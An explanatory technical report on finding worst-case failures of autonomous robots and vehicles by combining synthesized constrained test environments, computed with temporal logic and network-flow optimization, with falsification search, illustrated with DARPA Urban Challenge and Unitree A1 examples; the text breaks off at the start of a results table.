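# Finding worst-case failures of autonomous systems by combining constrained test environments with falsification

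## Background: two ways to test an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a legged robot or a spacecraft, that senses its surroundings and decides what to do without a human operator. Engineers test these machines before deployment, in simulation and on real ground, to find the conditions under which they fail. They use two different methods. In the first, the tester builds a *constrained test environment*, placing obstacles, doors or other vehicles so that the machine can reach its goal only by showing a chosen behaviour, such as reversing or replanning a route. In the second, called *falsification*, a program simulates one scenario many times, changing the details between runs, to look for a run that breaks a written requirement. In 2022 a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) proposed using the two in sequence, first building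 the environment and then searching inside it for the worst case.

In this report, the *system under test* is the robot, vehicle or controller being evaluated, and the *test environment* is everything around it that the tester controls.

### Why an ordinary run can miss the hard decision

In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles in city traffic. Caltech entered a Ford van named Alice. The team had driven it autonomously for more than 300 miles and simulated it for hours, and it had completed two rounds. In the third round it made a left turn, strayed from its planned path and began to stutter in the middle of a busy intersection.

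Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) later explained what had happened. One program braked the van hard whenever it came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. To protect the steering gear, the hardware interface also limited how fast the steering could move at low speed. Each rule was sensible alone, but in a slow, sharp left turn into traffic, the van could not steer quickly enough to stay on its path. When it strayed, the program braked, and the planner then issued a new path with an even sharper turn. This loop brought Alice close to a collision and eliminated it from the competition. The engineers had tested each component against informal assumptions about the others, and their test drives had never produced the combination of conditions that caused the failure.

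More road testing would help only slowly. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) reported, from a literature review, a focus group and interviews with practitioners, that nobody can cover all possible scenarios. Even millions of kilometres of road testing, which few can afford, may leave rare errors undiscovered.

Another problem, besides rarity, is that some decisions never come up in an easy setting. For example, a car in an empty car park pulls straight into its space. It would pass this test a thousand times from slightly different starting points, and the code that decides when to reverse and try again might never run.

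### Building the situation

DARPA's organisers dealt with this by hand. Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 came to an eight-day qualifying event on a former air force base, where the agency had laid more than four miles of barriers to form three courses. As DARPA describes them, the first made the vehicles merge into and out of two-way traffic on a tight circuit. The second included a run of parked cars and road obstacles nicknamed "The Gauntlet", and a parking space between other cars. On the third, vehicles had to work out when it was their turn to go at four-way stops, then make a U-turn and find a new route when they met road blocks. Eleven teams went through to the final.

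In the thesis chapter *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows*, Apurva Badithela of Caltech describes the parking test, in which barriers in front of the parking area and the neighbouring cars left so little room that a vehicle had to reverse and pull in repeatedly, correcting its angle a little each time. Nobody told the vehicle to reverse, but the obstacles made reversing the only way to park.

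Designing such a course takes an expert a lot of time, and the expert has to foresee how every vehicle might avoid the intended difficulty. The Caltech group therefore developed an algorithm to compute the obstacles, presented in *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021). Given a list of waypoints and a goal, the algorithm finds which moves to block so that the system can reach the goal only by way of the waypoints. Those blocks stay in place for the whole run, and the group next worked on a test environment that reacts to the system.

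Its demonstration had a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, perform a mock rescue. The robot had to leave the lab, reach a beaver in the hallway and bring it back. The tester wanted to see it use both of the lab's doors without telling it to. The robot left through door 2. After it reached the beaver, the test closed door 2, so the robot walked round to door 1. If it had left through door 1, the test would have closed that door instead. Either way, the robot could still complete its task. The tester does not need to know the robot's plan in advance, only the moves available to it.

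### Searching for a failure

Falsification begins with the scenario already in hand and looks for the details that make it go wrong. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the formal definition. Let *x* be a sequence of disturbances, for instance gusts of wind or sensor errors, and let *f*(*x*) be the sequence of states that the simulator produces in response. Let ψ stand for the requirement. Falsification is the task of finding

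*x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ,

that is, a disturbance whose outcome violates the requirement. Such an *x* is a *counterexample*. The search can treat the system as a black box: it needs to run the system, but not to read its code. Ernst (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021*, a report on a yearly competition between falsification tools, describes the same task as finding initial conditions and inputs, within given limits, that steer the system into a violation. The competition is still going, and Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, published the results of a recent round.

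In the definition by Corso and colleagues, the system and its environment are fixed and only the disturbances vary, so someone has to supply a scenario worth searching. Without one, a search that can move the other cars freely will probably make one of them ram the system, and that crash is uninformative. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute of North America made this point in workshop slides, arguing that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement when there is an adversarial agent on the road, and that a useful requirement needs an explicit "unless" clause.

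A search in an undemanding scenario can miss failures in the system's decisions. If the search varies the starting position and the ground friction in that empty car park, it may find a skid, but it is unlikely to reach the decision to reverse. Badithela's thesis notes that some tools also choose discrete settings, picking combinations of them systematically before a run starts. Those settings cannot respond to what the system does during the run, such as by closing a door behind the robot, whichever door it chose.

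### States, transitions and temporal logic

To compute a test environment, the tester needs a model of what the system can do. The Caltech work uses a *transition system*, which consists of a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the next state for each action available in a state. Labels mark which simple statements are true in each state. For example, "the robot is at door 1" is true in some states and false in the rest. For the A1, a state combines a location on a grid with a posture or movement such as lying, standing, walking or jumping. A run of the system is a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …. Blocking a move means deleting a transition.

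Such a model is deliberately crude. It includes the fact that door 2 is shut, but not how many seconds the door took to close, exactly where the robot stood, or how slippery the floor was. Omitting these details makes the computation manageable, and the omitted details are roughly what a search can still vary.

Requirements on runs need a language that can talk about order and time. *Temporal logic* adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

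- **Always** φ, written □φ: φ holds now and at every later point of the run.
- **Eventually** φ, written ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later point.
- φ **until** ψ, written φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every point before it.

"Eventually" and "always" can both be defined from "until". "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ". In the two-door test, the tester wants ◇door1 ∧ ◇door2 to hold, where ∧ means "and". This formula doesn't specify which door comes first. If the order mattered, the tester could add (¬door2) U door1, which rules out door 2 until the robot has been at door 1.

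The Caltech group uses *linear temporal logic* (LTL) to compute obstacles. In LTL, a statement is true or false at each step, and steps have no duration. Falsification more often uses *signal temporal logic* (STL), whose basic statements compare a measured quantity with a number and whose operators can be limited to a time window. Corso and colleagues give the example ◇[0,100] (*d* < 10), which requires the distance *d* to the goal to fall below 10 feet at some point in the next 100 seconds.

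A finite run can prove that "always stay off the grass" was broken, but not that "eventually reach the goal" was, because the robot might still arrive later. Adding a time window, such as a deadline of 100 seconds, solves this because a run of that length shows whether the robot reached the goal in time. The Caltech group instead lets the test engineer decide when to stop, then evaluates the run as though its final state repeated forever.

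### Robustness: how close a run came to failing

A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search little information. If one setting in a million leads to a crash, almost every run passes, and those passes don't indicate which setting to try next. Falsification tools therefore usually compute the *robustness* of a run, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. The magnitude measures how strongly the run satisfies or violates the requirement.

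The score of a basic comparison *f*(*x*) > *c* is the margin *f*(*x*) − *c*, as *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) sets out. Each operator then takes the minimum or maximum of the scores of the statements it applies to.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| *x* < *c* | *c* − *x* |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
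| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the minimum of φ's robustness over the time window |
| eventually φ | the maximum of φ's robustness over the time window |
| φ until ψ | for each moment, the smaller of ψ's robustness there and φ's lowest robustness before it; then the largest of these results |

The rules work this way because an "always" requirement must hold even at the worst moment, while an "eventually" requirement has to hold only once.

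Suppose a car's speed must always stay below 120. A simulated run gives speeds of 60, 95, 112 and 104, so the margins are 60, 25, 8 and 16. The run's score is the smallest margin, +8. A second run with a different throttle input peaks at 117 and scores +3. Both runs pass, but the second came closer to failing, so a search would try inputs more like the second. A run that peaks at 123 scores −3, which makes it a counterexample to the requirement.

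The limit of 120 comes from a standard benchmark, a model of an automatic transmission. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) pairs it with a limit of 4,780 on engine rotation, and this combination shows a weakness in the method. Suppose the speed peaks at 112 and the engine rotation at 4,770. The margins are 8 and 10, so the minimum rule returns 8 and the search keeps trying to raise the speed, even though the engine rotation is within about 0.2 per cent of its limit and the speed only within about 7 per cent. The score mixes quantities with different units, and the one with the smaller numbers tends to dominate. Rescaling helps if the tester knows the range of each quantity.

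The minimum also discards information. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) describes a 30-second run of the same kind of model, with limits of 4,000 on engine rotation and 100 on speed. The speed was over its limit after the twentieth second, but the score depended only on the worst instant of engine rotation. With an averaging score, which counts every violation for as long as it lasts, the search found a run with more severe violations. What counts as the worst case therefore depends on the measure the tester chooses.

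### The proposal to combine the two

In October 2022, Badithela, Graebener and colleagues suggested joining the methods in their preprint *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems*, which introduced the two-door test. They placed their work between falsification and hand-designed courses like DARPA's. The engineer still decides which behaviour to look for, but writes it as a formula, and an optimization computes the obstacles. They called this approach complementary to falsification because, once the environment exists, falsification can search it for the worst-case scenario, which "can provide confidence that the system will behave correctly ...". They also imagined using falsification to refine the environments.

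That sentence makes two claims, and the second is much stronger. Finding the worst case in one test requires a good search. Confidence about how the system will operate outside the test requires a further argument, which the preprint doesn't give. The conference version by Badithela, Graebener and colleagues (2023) keeps the remark about the worst case but omits the clause about confidence. The later version is tighter in many places and the cut may have been for space, so it doesn't necessarily mean the claim was withdrawn.

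Graebener, Badithela and colleagues (2024) restated the idea in more practical terms in *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems with Temporal Logic*. They observed that falsification algorithms typically need a well-defined test environment and find a failure by fine-tuning the parameters within it. Their method produces the environment and leaves continuous quantities open. They suggested searching over the exact positions and orientations of moving test agents, friction coefficients and the timing of events. In the two-door test, the search would look for how late door 2 can start to close, and how slippery the floor can be, before the robot stumbles or gets stuck.

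Neither paper reports a search for the settings under which the intended behaviour breaks down, and the 2022 preprint does not list one among its plans for future work. The 2022 experiments used a simulated robot in a corridor and two tests on the A1. One was the rescue, and in the other the robot had to jump, lie down and stand before it could reach the beaver. The 2024 experiments used simulated grids and a pair of four-legged robots, in tests that, for example, route the system into a low-fuel state or over difficult terrain. These runs show that the computed environments bring out the intended behaviour. The procedure below is therefore a reconstruction. Its first two steps come from what the Caltech group built, and the rest come from how falsification normally works.

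1. Write down what the system must achieve and, separately, what behaviour the test must bring out.
2. Compute which moves to block, and when, so that every successful run shows the behaviour and a correctly built system can still succeed.
3. List the quantities left open, give each a permitted range, and express the requirement as a robustness score.
4. Run the search for the lowest score within a fixed number of simulations.
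5. Replay the worst case found, and check that the failure is real and that the test was still fair.
6. State what the result supports, and over what range of conditions.

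## Stating what the test must show and what makes it fair

The tester begins by writing two formulas. The *system objective* is the requirement the system must meet, which the system's designers know in advance. The *test objective* describes the behaviour the tester wants to observe, and the designers don't see it. Graebener (2024), in *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation*, argues that revealing the whole test to the designers would defeat the purpose of testing.

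*Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, the next chapter of Badithela's thesis, has an example with a robot that must manage its fuel. The robot, again the A1, walks across a grid to a goal. In the model it has a tank of 10 units, each move uses one unit, and entering the refuelling station in the bottom-right corner fills the tank again. Its system objective is to reach the goal without ever running dry:

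◇goal ∧ □¬(fuel = 0).

On a short, open route the robot might never need the station, and the tester would learn nothing about how it decides to refuel. The tester therefore wants to see it in the three lowest rows with less than two units left, too little to go straight to the goal:

◇(*y* < 4 ∧ fuel < 2),

where *y* is the row. This is a demanding situation. With one unit left, any step empties the tank unless it leads into the station, so the robot must have planned its route to end up right beside it.

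An empty tank also satisfies the test objective, so a robot whose tank empties in the lower rows meets the test objective but fails the system objective. Both can happen because the test objective describes a situation rather than a criterion for passing.

The numbers 4 and 2 suit this particular grid. In two other experiments, the group wrote the same idea more directly as ◇(*d* > *f*), where *d* is the distance to the goal and *f* is the remaining fuel.

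### Five patterns for writing the objectives

The Caltech group builds both objectives from five patterns that are common in specifications of robot missions. The arrow → means "if … then".

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | ◇*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇*p*ₘ | collect rock and ice, in any order |
| Sequenced visit | ◇(*p*₀ ∧ ◇(*p*₁ ∧ … ◇*p*ₘ)) | collect rock, then ice |
| Safety | □¬*p* | never let the fuel reach zero |
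| Instantaneous reaction | □(*p* → *q*) | whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car is stationary |
| Delayed reaction | □(*p* → ◇*q*) | after collecting a sample, drop it off at some point |

A test objective may contain only visits and sequenced visits. A system objective must also contain at least one of these, since the robot needs somewhere to finish, and it can include any of the other patterns. Safety rules and reactions belong in the system objective because a robot can't avoid a forbidden area, or react correctly to an event, unless someone has given it the rule.

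The sequenced visit formula, ◇(door1 ∧ ◇door2), allows a robot to visit door 2 before door 1, as long as it visits door 2 again afterward. Ruling out the early visit requires adding an "until" formula, which isn't one of the five patterns.

Reactions need extra care. If *p* never happens, □(*p* → ◇*q*) is true whatever the robot does about *q*. The group's mock Mars mission shows the problem. The robot must reach a goal, keep some fuel in the tank, and drop off any rock or ice it collects:

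◇goal ∧ □¬(fuel = 0) ∧ □((rock ∨ ice) → ◇drop-off),

where ∨ means "or". A robot could satisfy this by walking around every sample. The tester therefore puts the triggers into the test objective:

◇rock ∧ ◇ice ∧ ◇(*d* > *f*).

Now every successful run includes both kinds of sample, and a robot that has collected them must also drop them off. In the trial with a real A1, the robot visited the rock and the ice, refuelled twice, and went to the drop-off point before the goal.

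The test objective must not include the drop-off. If the tester added ◇drop-off, the obstacles would steer the robot to the drop-off point, and the run would no longer show whether the robot would have gone there on its own.

### What the tester can block

The *test harness* is a function *H* that gives, for each state *s*, the set *H*(*s*) of system actions the tester can block there. A *static obstacle*, such as a wall, blocks a transition for the whole test. A *reactive obstacle*, such as a door, can block it for part of the test. A *test agent*, such as a second robot, occupies a state and keeps the system out of it. In the group's examples, the harness never includes standing still, so the tester can confine the robot but can't force it to move.

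A harness can be very small. In the test where the A1 had to jump, lie down and stand, the harness contained only the final step through each of three doors. The robot performed a movement in front of a door, and a light turned green or red. In the recorded run, the robot stood at door 2, jumped and stood at door 1, and lay down at door 3 before a light turned green.

The *test strategy* is the rule for using the harness. It takes the sequence of states so far, *s*₀, …, *s*ₖ, and returns the actions in *H*(*s*ₖ) to block now. The history matters because the test may need to block different actions in the same place at different times, as with the doors in the rescue test.

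### What the system may take for granted

A hard test can still be fair. The group lists four assumptions that the system may make about the test environment, and the test strategy has to respect all of them:

1. The environment contains only static obstacles, reactive obstacles and test agents, and the system has a model of how the agents move.
2. The environment does nothing that makes unsafe behaviour inevitable. For example, it doesn't block an action after the system has committed to it, and a test agent doesn't drive into the system.
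3. The environment never closes off every path to the goal.
4. If the system and the environment get into a *livelock*, where the system stays in one place or goes round in circles, the system has the option of breaking out and taking another path.

A path to the goal must exist from the system's point of view. Suppose a gate across the only route opens once the robot has visited a checkpoint. The tester knows the gate can open, but the robot sees only a shut gate and has no reason to visit the checkpoint, so it could reasonably give up. The group therefore requires that, at each stage of the test, there is a route past all the obstacles that may be present, even if those obstacles never move. Unlike an obstacle, a test agent may briefly block the only route, but it must move off at the next step.

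Linear temporal logic can't express this assumption, because its formulas describe what happens along one run, while the existence of a path concerns what the robot could still do. The usual methods for computing a controller from such formulas also require it to succeed against the worst possible opponent. Here that opponent would block the robot forever, so no controller could succeed. Graebener and colleagues describe the actual relationship as neither fully adversarial nor fully cooperative, since the tester leaves a way to the goal but doesn't help the robot take it.

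In return, the system must start where the tester puts it, avoid collisions, and meet its objective, and its low-level controllers must carry out the moves in the model. The group also assumes that the system can observe every block in its current state before it commits to an action. This holds by definition on a grid, but on a real floor someone has to decide how close a walking robot must be to a door to count as committed, and the definitions give no distance. This omission starts to matter once a search varies when the door closes.

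### Feasible tests that still leave a choice

A system strategy is *correct* if it meets these obligations whenever the four assumptions hold. A test strategy is *feasible* if the available obstacles and agents can carry it out, a correct system strategy exists, and every run of a correct system satisfies both the system objective and the test objective.

A feasible test can still be a poor one. For example, the obstacles might leave only one corridor from start to finish, so the robot has no decisions to make. Graebener adds that a test shouldn't prevent a faulty system from making wrong decisions, because the tester wants to see whether it chooses correctly when it has alternatives. The refuelling test, for instance, allows the robot to run out of fuel.

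To measure this freedom, the group pairs each state in a run with a record of the run's progress towards the two objectives. Two runs count as distinct if they share no step, where a step is a move from one such pair to the next. A feasible strategy is *not overly restrictive* if it allows the largest possible set of mutually distinct runs by correct systems. For the Mars mission, one layout of obstacles allowed one such run and a better layout allowed two. The trial on the real robot used the first layout.

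The definition counts only the runs of correct systems, so a tester could block every fatal mistake without lowering the count. The computation protects the system's freedom to fail by picking the layout with the fewest blocks among those that score equally.

### What the guarantee covers

All of this leads to one guarantee. For every run that can occur under the test strategy, if the run satisfies the system objective, then it also satisfies the test objective. Badithela and Murray had already aimed for this with their fixed obstacles. For the refuelling robot, there are four cases:

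| | Robot was low on fuel in the lower rows | Robot was never in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with fuel in the tank | Pass | Impossible under the test strategy |
| Ran dry or never arrived | Failure in or after the hard situation | Failure without reaching the hard situation |

If the guarantee were the only requirement, a tester could satisfy it by walling the robot in completely, since no run would succeed and the implication would hold for every run. The feasibility requirement rules this out. The problem does occur in practice. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* reports that a direct attempt to compute static obstacles with a standard synthesis method produced an impossible layout of this kind.

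The guarantee doesn't cover the runs in the bottom row of the table. Once the robot has made a wrong move, it may never reach the situation the tester intended. For example, it might walk into a wall near the start, which would be a real failure but wouldn't test the decision to refuel. Falsification looks specifically for failing runs, so the search has to be set up to handle these early failures separately.

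The thesis chapter also concludes that if a test fails, the fault lies in the system's design. This follows within the model, but in a physical test it holds only if the doors, agents and sensors satisfied the four assumptions during that run.

### Specifying faults instead of situations

A tester can also start from a class of faults, such as an output stuck at "off". *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that takes such a class and a specification of the system, and computes a test strategy that makes any system with one of those faults violate the specification.

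One of their examples is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. A camera must take a picture when a car on the farm road races off as soon as its light turns green. Suppose the camera signal is stuck at "off". The specification doesn't fix when the lights change, so the test has to react to them. The test strategy first signals that no car is waiting, until the highway has a green light. It then signals a waiting car until the farm road's light turns green, and immediately signals that the car has gone. The controller must now take a picture, and the faulty one breaks the specification because it can't.

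If the tool finds a strategy and the tester runs it for long enough, the test is guaranteed to reveal every fault in the class, in every system that is otherwise correct, however the uncontrollable parts of the environment behave. The fault may be always present, present from some point on, recurring, or a single event. The tool first looks for a strategy that reveals the single event, because that strategy will also reveal the more persistent kinds.

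In the fault-based approach, a pass after a long enough run shows that an otherwise correct system doesn't have the chosen fault, whereas a pass in the Caltech approach shows that the robot has been through the hard situation.

The method requires a lot of specification work from the tester. Bloem and colleagues applied it to a component that handles faults on the Eu:CROPIS satellite. Their specification needed six groups of assumptions and thirteen groups of guarantees about on/off signals, and the slowest computation took about 27 hours. Graebener and colleagues object that fault models become intractable for complex system-level failures that involve many outputs at once. A robot that misjudges when to refuel probably has no single stuck signal for the tester to specify.

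The guarantee also does not always cover a fault that appears only after a particular input. In one small example, an output must switch on whenever the input alternates. The strategy alternates the input at every step, starting with "on", so it misses a system that goes wrong only if the first input is "off". Computing several different strategies for the same fault reduces this risk.

In the satellite study, the researchers made small changes to the component's code and kept 73 versions that violated the specification. Their strategies, running for 80 steps each, exposed 52 of them. Random inputs exposed 69 in 10,000 steps and no more in 100,000, but they missed three that the strategies exposed. Exposing those three took several rounds of a non-critical error followed by a restart, and then a severe error or a reset. Random inputs are very unlikely to produce such a sequence.

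Fault-based strategies work better for a component with a few on/off signals, a written specification and a known worry, such as a safe mode that never switches on. They also suit a standard that several vendors implement, because the same tests apply to every implementation. For a whole robot, the tester can usually name a hard situation more easily than a bug, so a test objective is more practical. It also lets a later search find a fault that nobody had thought of.

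### How specification mistakes show up

Some mistakes become obvious when the tester tries to compute the obstacles. If the model contains no path to the goal, the computation finds no route and places no obstacles. If there are paths to the goal but none passes through the test behaviour, the solver reports that the problem has no solution, because the obstacles would have to block every path and also leave one open. A tester who wrote ◇(fuel = 0) for the refuelling robot would get this result, since no run that empties the tank can succeed.

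The computation reports no error when the test objective is too weak. With ◇(fuel < 10), for example, a robot that starts with a full tank meets the objective on its first ordinary step, so the computation finds routes to the goal and blocks none of them. A layout without obstacles is therefore a warning that the robot would show the behaviour anyway.

A missing trigger is harder to notice. If the tester of the Mars mission left out ◇rock and ◇ice, the robot could pass without touching a sample, and the result would look like any other pass. The tester has to check the log to see whether the trigger occurred.

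The fault-based method can give an earlier warning of loose requirements. When Bloem and colleagues' tool finds no strategy for a fault, the specification may be so loose that a system with a stuck output still satisfies it. If the specification is contradictory, no system can satisfy it, so any set of tests trivially counts as complete. The researchers therefore check that some system can meet the specification before they compute any tests.

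Graebener warns that even with a sound specification, the result may be inconclusive if the tester stops the run too soon. The Caltech group assumes that the engineer allows a reasonable amount of time, but someone has to specify that time in seconds before a search can run thousands of simulations unattended.

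## Computing the constraints on the test environment

The tester now has two formulas and a list of moves that the harness can block, and must work out which moves to block and when during the run. A person could do this by eye on a small map, but there are too many possible routes once fuel levels or the order of events matter. The Caltech group therefore restates the question as a problem about paths through a graph and gives it to a standard solver.

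A small grid example from *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* illustrates the whole method. A robot starts in cell C1 and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It has to reach either of two goals, and the run ends when it does.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | goal | | checkpoint | | goal |
| 2 | | | | | |
| 1 | checkpoint | | start | | checkpoint |

The system objective is ◇goal. The tester wants the robot to pass through at least one checkpoint on the way, so the test objective is ◇checkpoint. On the open grid the robot can avoid all three checkpoints, for instance by taking the path C1, C2, B2, B3, A3.

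### From two formulas to one graph

Software first translates each formula into an *automaton*, a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them during the run. The automaton for ◇checkpoint has two states, "not yet" and "done". It switches to "done" when the robot enters a checkpoint and never switches back. "Done" is its *accepting state*, which marks the formula as satisfied.

The group uses Büchi automata, a standard type designed for infinite runs. Simpler automata for finite runs would have been enough for these objectives, but Spot, a well-documented tool, already translated formulas into Büchi automata.

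Pairing the two automata gives a record of progress on both objectives. The group calls this record the history variable, shortened here to "stage". The grid has four stages, one for each combination of whether the goal has been reached and whether the checkpoint has been visited. The Mars mission, with its samples, fuel and drop-off rule, has 36 stages.

The next step combines the stages with the model of the system into a *product graph*. Each node is a pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* is a state of the system and *q* is a stage. An edge leads from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, *q′*) if the system can move from *s* to *s′* and that move takes stage *q* to *q′*. Every possible run is a path through this graph. Cell B2 appears twice, once for before the robot has visited a checkpoint and once for after. The 15 cells of the grid become 27 nodes: 10 cells the robot can occupy before it has visited a checkpoint,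 13 it can occupy afterwards, and two versions of each goal.

Three kinds of node matter:

- The *source* is the start of the test.
- A *target* is any node where the robot has met the system objective.
- An *intermediate* node is one where the robot has met the test objective but not yet the system objective.

A *bypass path* is a path from the source to a target that touches no intermediate node. A robot that takes one succeeds without showing the behaviour. The tester has to cut every bypass path and leave other paths to a target open.

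Cutting an edge of the product graph blocks one of the system's moves at one stage of the test, so a door can be open at one stage and shut at another.

### The optimization

Many sets of cuts would remove the bypass paths, but some leave the robot hardly any choice. The method uses *network flow* to find the most permissive set. Each edge is like a pipe that can carry one unit of water. The maximum flow from the source to the targets then equals the largest number of routes that share no edge, which is the number used to define whether a test is overly restrictive.

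For each edge *e*, the program chooses a number *d*ₑ, which is 1 for a cut edge and 0 for an edge that stays, and a flow *f*ₑ. It then solves

maximize *F* − (1/|*E*|) · Σ *d*ₑ,

where *F* is the total flow out of the source and |*E*| is the number of edges. The best flow is always a whole number, while the second term is a fraction between 0 and 1. One more route is therefore always worth more than any saving in cuts, so the solver finds the largest number of routes first and uses the number of cuts only to break ties.

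The solution has to satisfy five conditions:

1. Only moves in the test harness can have *d*ₑ = 1.
2. Each *f*ₑ lies between 0 and 1, and the flow into a node equals the flow out of it, except at the source and the targets.
3. A cut edge carries no flow: *d*ₑ + *f*ₑ ≤ 1.
4. No bypass path survives. Every node *v* outside the intermediate set has a number μᵥ between 0 and 1, with μ(source) − μ(target) ≥ 1. Every edge from *u* to *v* that touches no intermediate node satisfies *d*ᵤᵥ ≥ μᵤ − μᵥ.
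5. At every stage, the system still has a path to its goal as far as it can tell.

The objective and the conditions are all linear. The *d*ₑ must be whole numbers, while the other variables can be fractions. This makes the problem a *mixed-integer linear program*, or MILP, and good commercial solvers exist for MILPs.

Condition 4 is the least obvious. It helps to think of μ as a height. The source has height 1 and every target has height 0, so any path between them has to go down somewhere. The condition allows a downward step only on a cut edge. To prove that this removes every bypass path, take any path *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ from the source to a target that avoids the intermediate nodes, and add up the inequality along it:

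*d*(*v*₀,*v*₁) + … + *d*(*v*ₖ₋₁,*v*ₖ) ≥ (μ₀ − μ₁) + (μ₁ − μ₂) + … + (μₖ₋₁ − μₖ) = μ₀ − μₖ ≥ 1.

The middle terms cancel, leaving only the heights of the two ends. Each *d* is 0 or 1, so at least one must be 1, and the path contains a cut.

Condition 5 prevents the solver from relying on a route that the robot has no reason to expect, such as one through a gate that opens later. It uses a second graph, the product of the system model and the system objective alone, which leaves out everything the robot doesn't know about the test. For each stage and each state where a run can enter it, the program applies all of the stage's cuts at once to a fresh copy of this graph. At least one unit of flow must still be able to get from that state to the goal. Fixed obstacles don't need this check because any route that exists is open from the start.

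The check starts from the point where a stage begins, so it relies on the robot being able to retrace its steps. The group assumes that every move is reversible, except a move into a final state. For a system with one-way moves, the tester would have to show the system a block before it gets trapped, or check after solving that a path remains from every cut and solve again if any cut has none.

Conditions 4 and 5 hold for every solution the solver accepts, even if it isn't the best one. A tester who runs out of time can stop the solver early and still have a test that no successful run can bypass, although it may leave the robot fewer routes than the best solution would.

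### The four obstacles on the grid

For fixed obstacles, the program adds the rule that a move is blocked either at every stage or at none. A wall blocks movement in both directions, so another rule requires a move and its reverse to be either both blocked or both allowed. For this grid, Floras, the group's software for the method, returns four walls: between A2 and B2, between B2 and B3, between D2 and E2, and between D3 and E3.

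The robot can now enter the left goal only from A2 or B3. It can reach A2 only from the checkpoint at A1, and B3 only from the checkpoint at C3. It can enter the right goal only from E2, which it can reach only from the checkpoint at E1. Three separate routes remain, one through each checkpoint. No layout could leave more, since only three moves lead out of the starting cell.

These four walls correspond to 14 cuts in the product graph. The four that matter separate the cells at height 1 from those at height 0 before the robot has visited a checkpoint. Three more block movement through the same walls in the opposite direction. The fourth wall needs no reverse cut because it borders a goal, and the robot never leaves a goal. The remaining seven repeat these cuts for the stage after the checkpoint, and are included only because a wall can't disappear when the robot reaches a checkpoint.

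The mirror image of this layout scores exactly the same. The solver returns only one of the equally good layouts, which is a problem when a search has to start from it.

### Blocks that depend on what the robot did

The two-door rescue needs blocks that change during the run. Its model has only seven states: the start, a spot inside the lab at each door, the beaver's location, a spot in the corridor at each door, and the lab as the goal. The product of this model and the stages has 15 nodes.

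The bypass paths are the runs in which the robot leaves and returns by the same door. Two cuts remove them, each blocking the way back into the lab through one door until the robot has been to the other. A fixed layout with ordinary doors couldn't do this, because the robot can't leave or return through a door that stays shut, and if both doors stay open it can use the same one twice.

In another solution, the test shuts the first door the robot approaches inside the lab and sends it to the other one before it has left. This also takes two cuts and leaves two routes, so the two solutions score the same. But this one makes the robot change its plan near the start, while the other makes it do so on the way home with the beaver. The group's algorithm returned the solution with the later change. A tester who wanted the earlier one would have to specify that, for example by removing the return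 doors from the harness.

To run a test, the tester turns the cuts into a lookup table that gives the blocked moves for each stage. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* describes three ways to apply the table. Obstacles can appear only while the robot is next to them, they can all appear when the stage begins, or they can appear one by one as the robot reaches them and stay until the stage changes. All three block the same moves, so they are the same test in the discrete model. In a physical test, however, the robot may see a closed door from across the room in one version and only on arrival in another.

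### Three versions of the method

The group arrived at this program on its third attempt. Badithela and Murray's 2021 method worked directly on the system's graph, without automata, and handled only a list of waypoints in a fixed order. It searched for sets of routes between consecutive waypoints, tried their combinations, and used an integer program to cut the shortcuts while preserving the chosen routes. The number of combinations grows very quickly. On random grids the average running time rose exponentially with grid size, and Badithela and Murray concluded that the method wasn't practical for larger examples.

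In 2022, Badithela and colleagues introduced the product graph and replaced the enumeration with a game between two players. The tester chooses the cuts and wants plenty of flow from the source to the intermediate nodes and on to the targets. The system responds by pushing as much flow as it can along bypass paths. The tester minimizes, and the system maximizes,

1/*F* + λ · (bypass flow),

where λ sets the penalty for a bypass. For the robot experiments the group used λ = 1000. The cuts could take fractional values, which was supposed to make the problem easier.

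The 2022 preprint said this game could be solved efficiently because it was "convex-concave", a property that lets an algorithm move steadily towards the best answer. The later thesis chapter corrects this. The tester's side of the problem is not convex, and there is no known polynomial-time method for it. The game also penalizes bypass flow but doesn't forbid it, so even an optimal solution could leave a bypass path open.

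The current program came from an attempt to repair the game. The group replaced the system's maximization with its *dual*, an equivalent minimization. This left a single problem, but it multiplied unknowns together, so it was also hard to solve. They then noticed that whenever the bypass flow was zero, the extra variables from the dual had the same values as the cuts. Setting the two equal, and allowing only 0 or 1, turned "no bypass" into a firm condition and made the whole problem linear. The heights μ in condition 4 are left over from that dual.

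Graebener and colleagues published this version in 2024. On the two tests that both methods could solve, the rescue and the motion primitives, it was about three orders of magnitude faster than the other method. The thesis chapter attributes much of the speedup to the solver, Gurobi, rather than to the mathematics, because developers have put far more work into fast algorithms for MILPs than for games of this kind.

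### Results on the A1 robots

These are the sizes and solving times of the 2024 program for tests with fixed or reactive obstacles:

| Test | 0-or-1 variables | Solving time | Cuts | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
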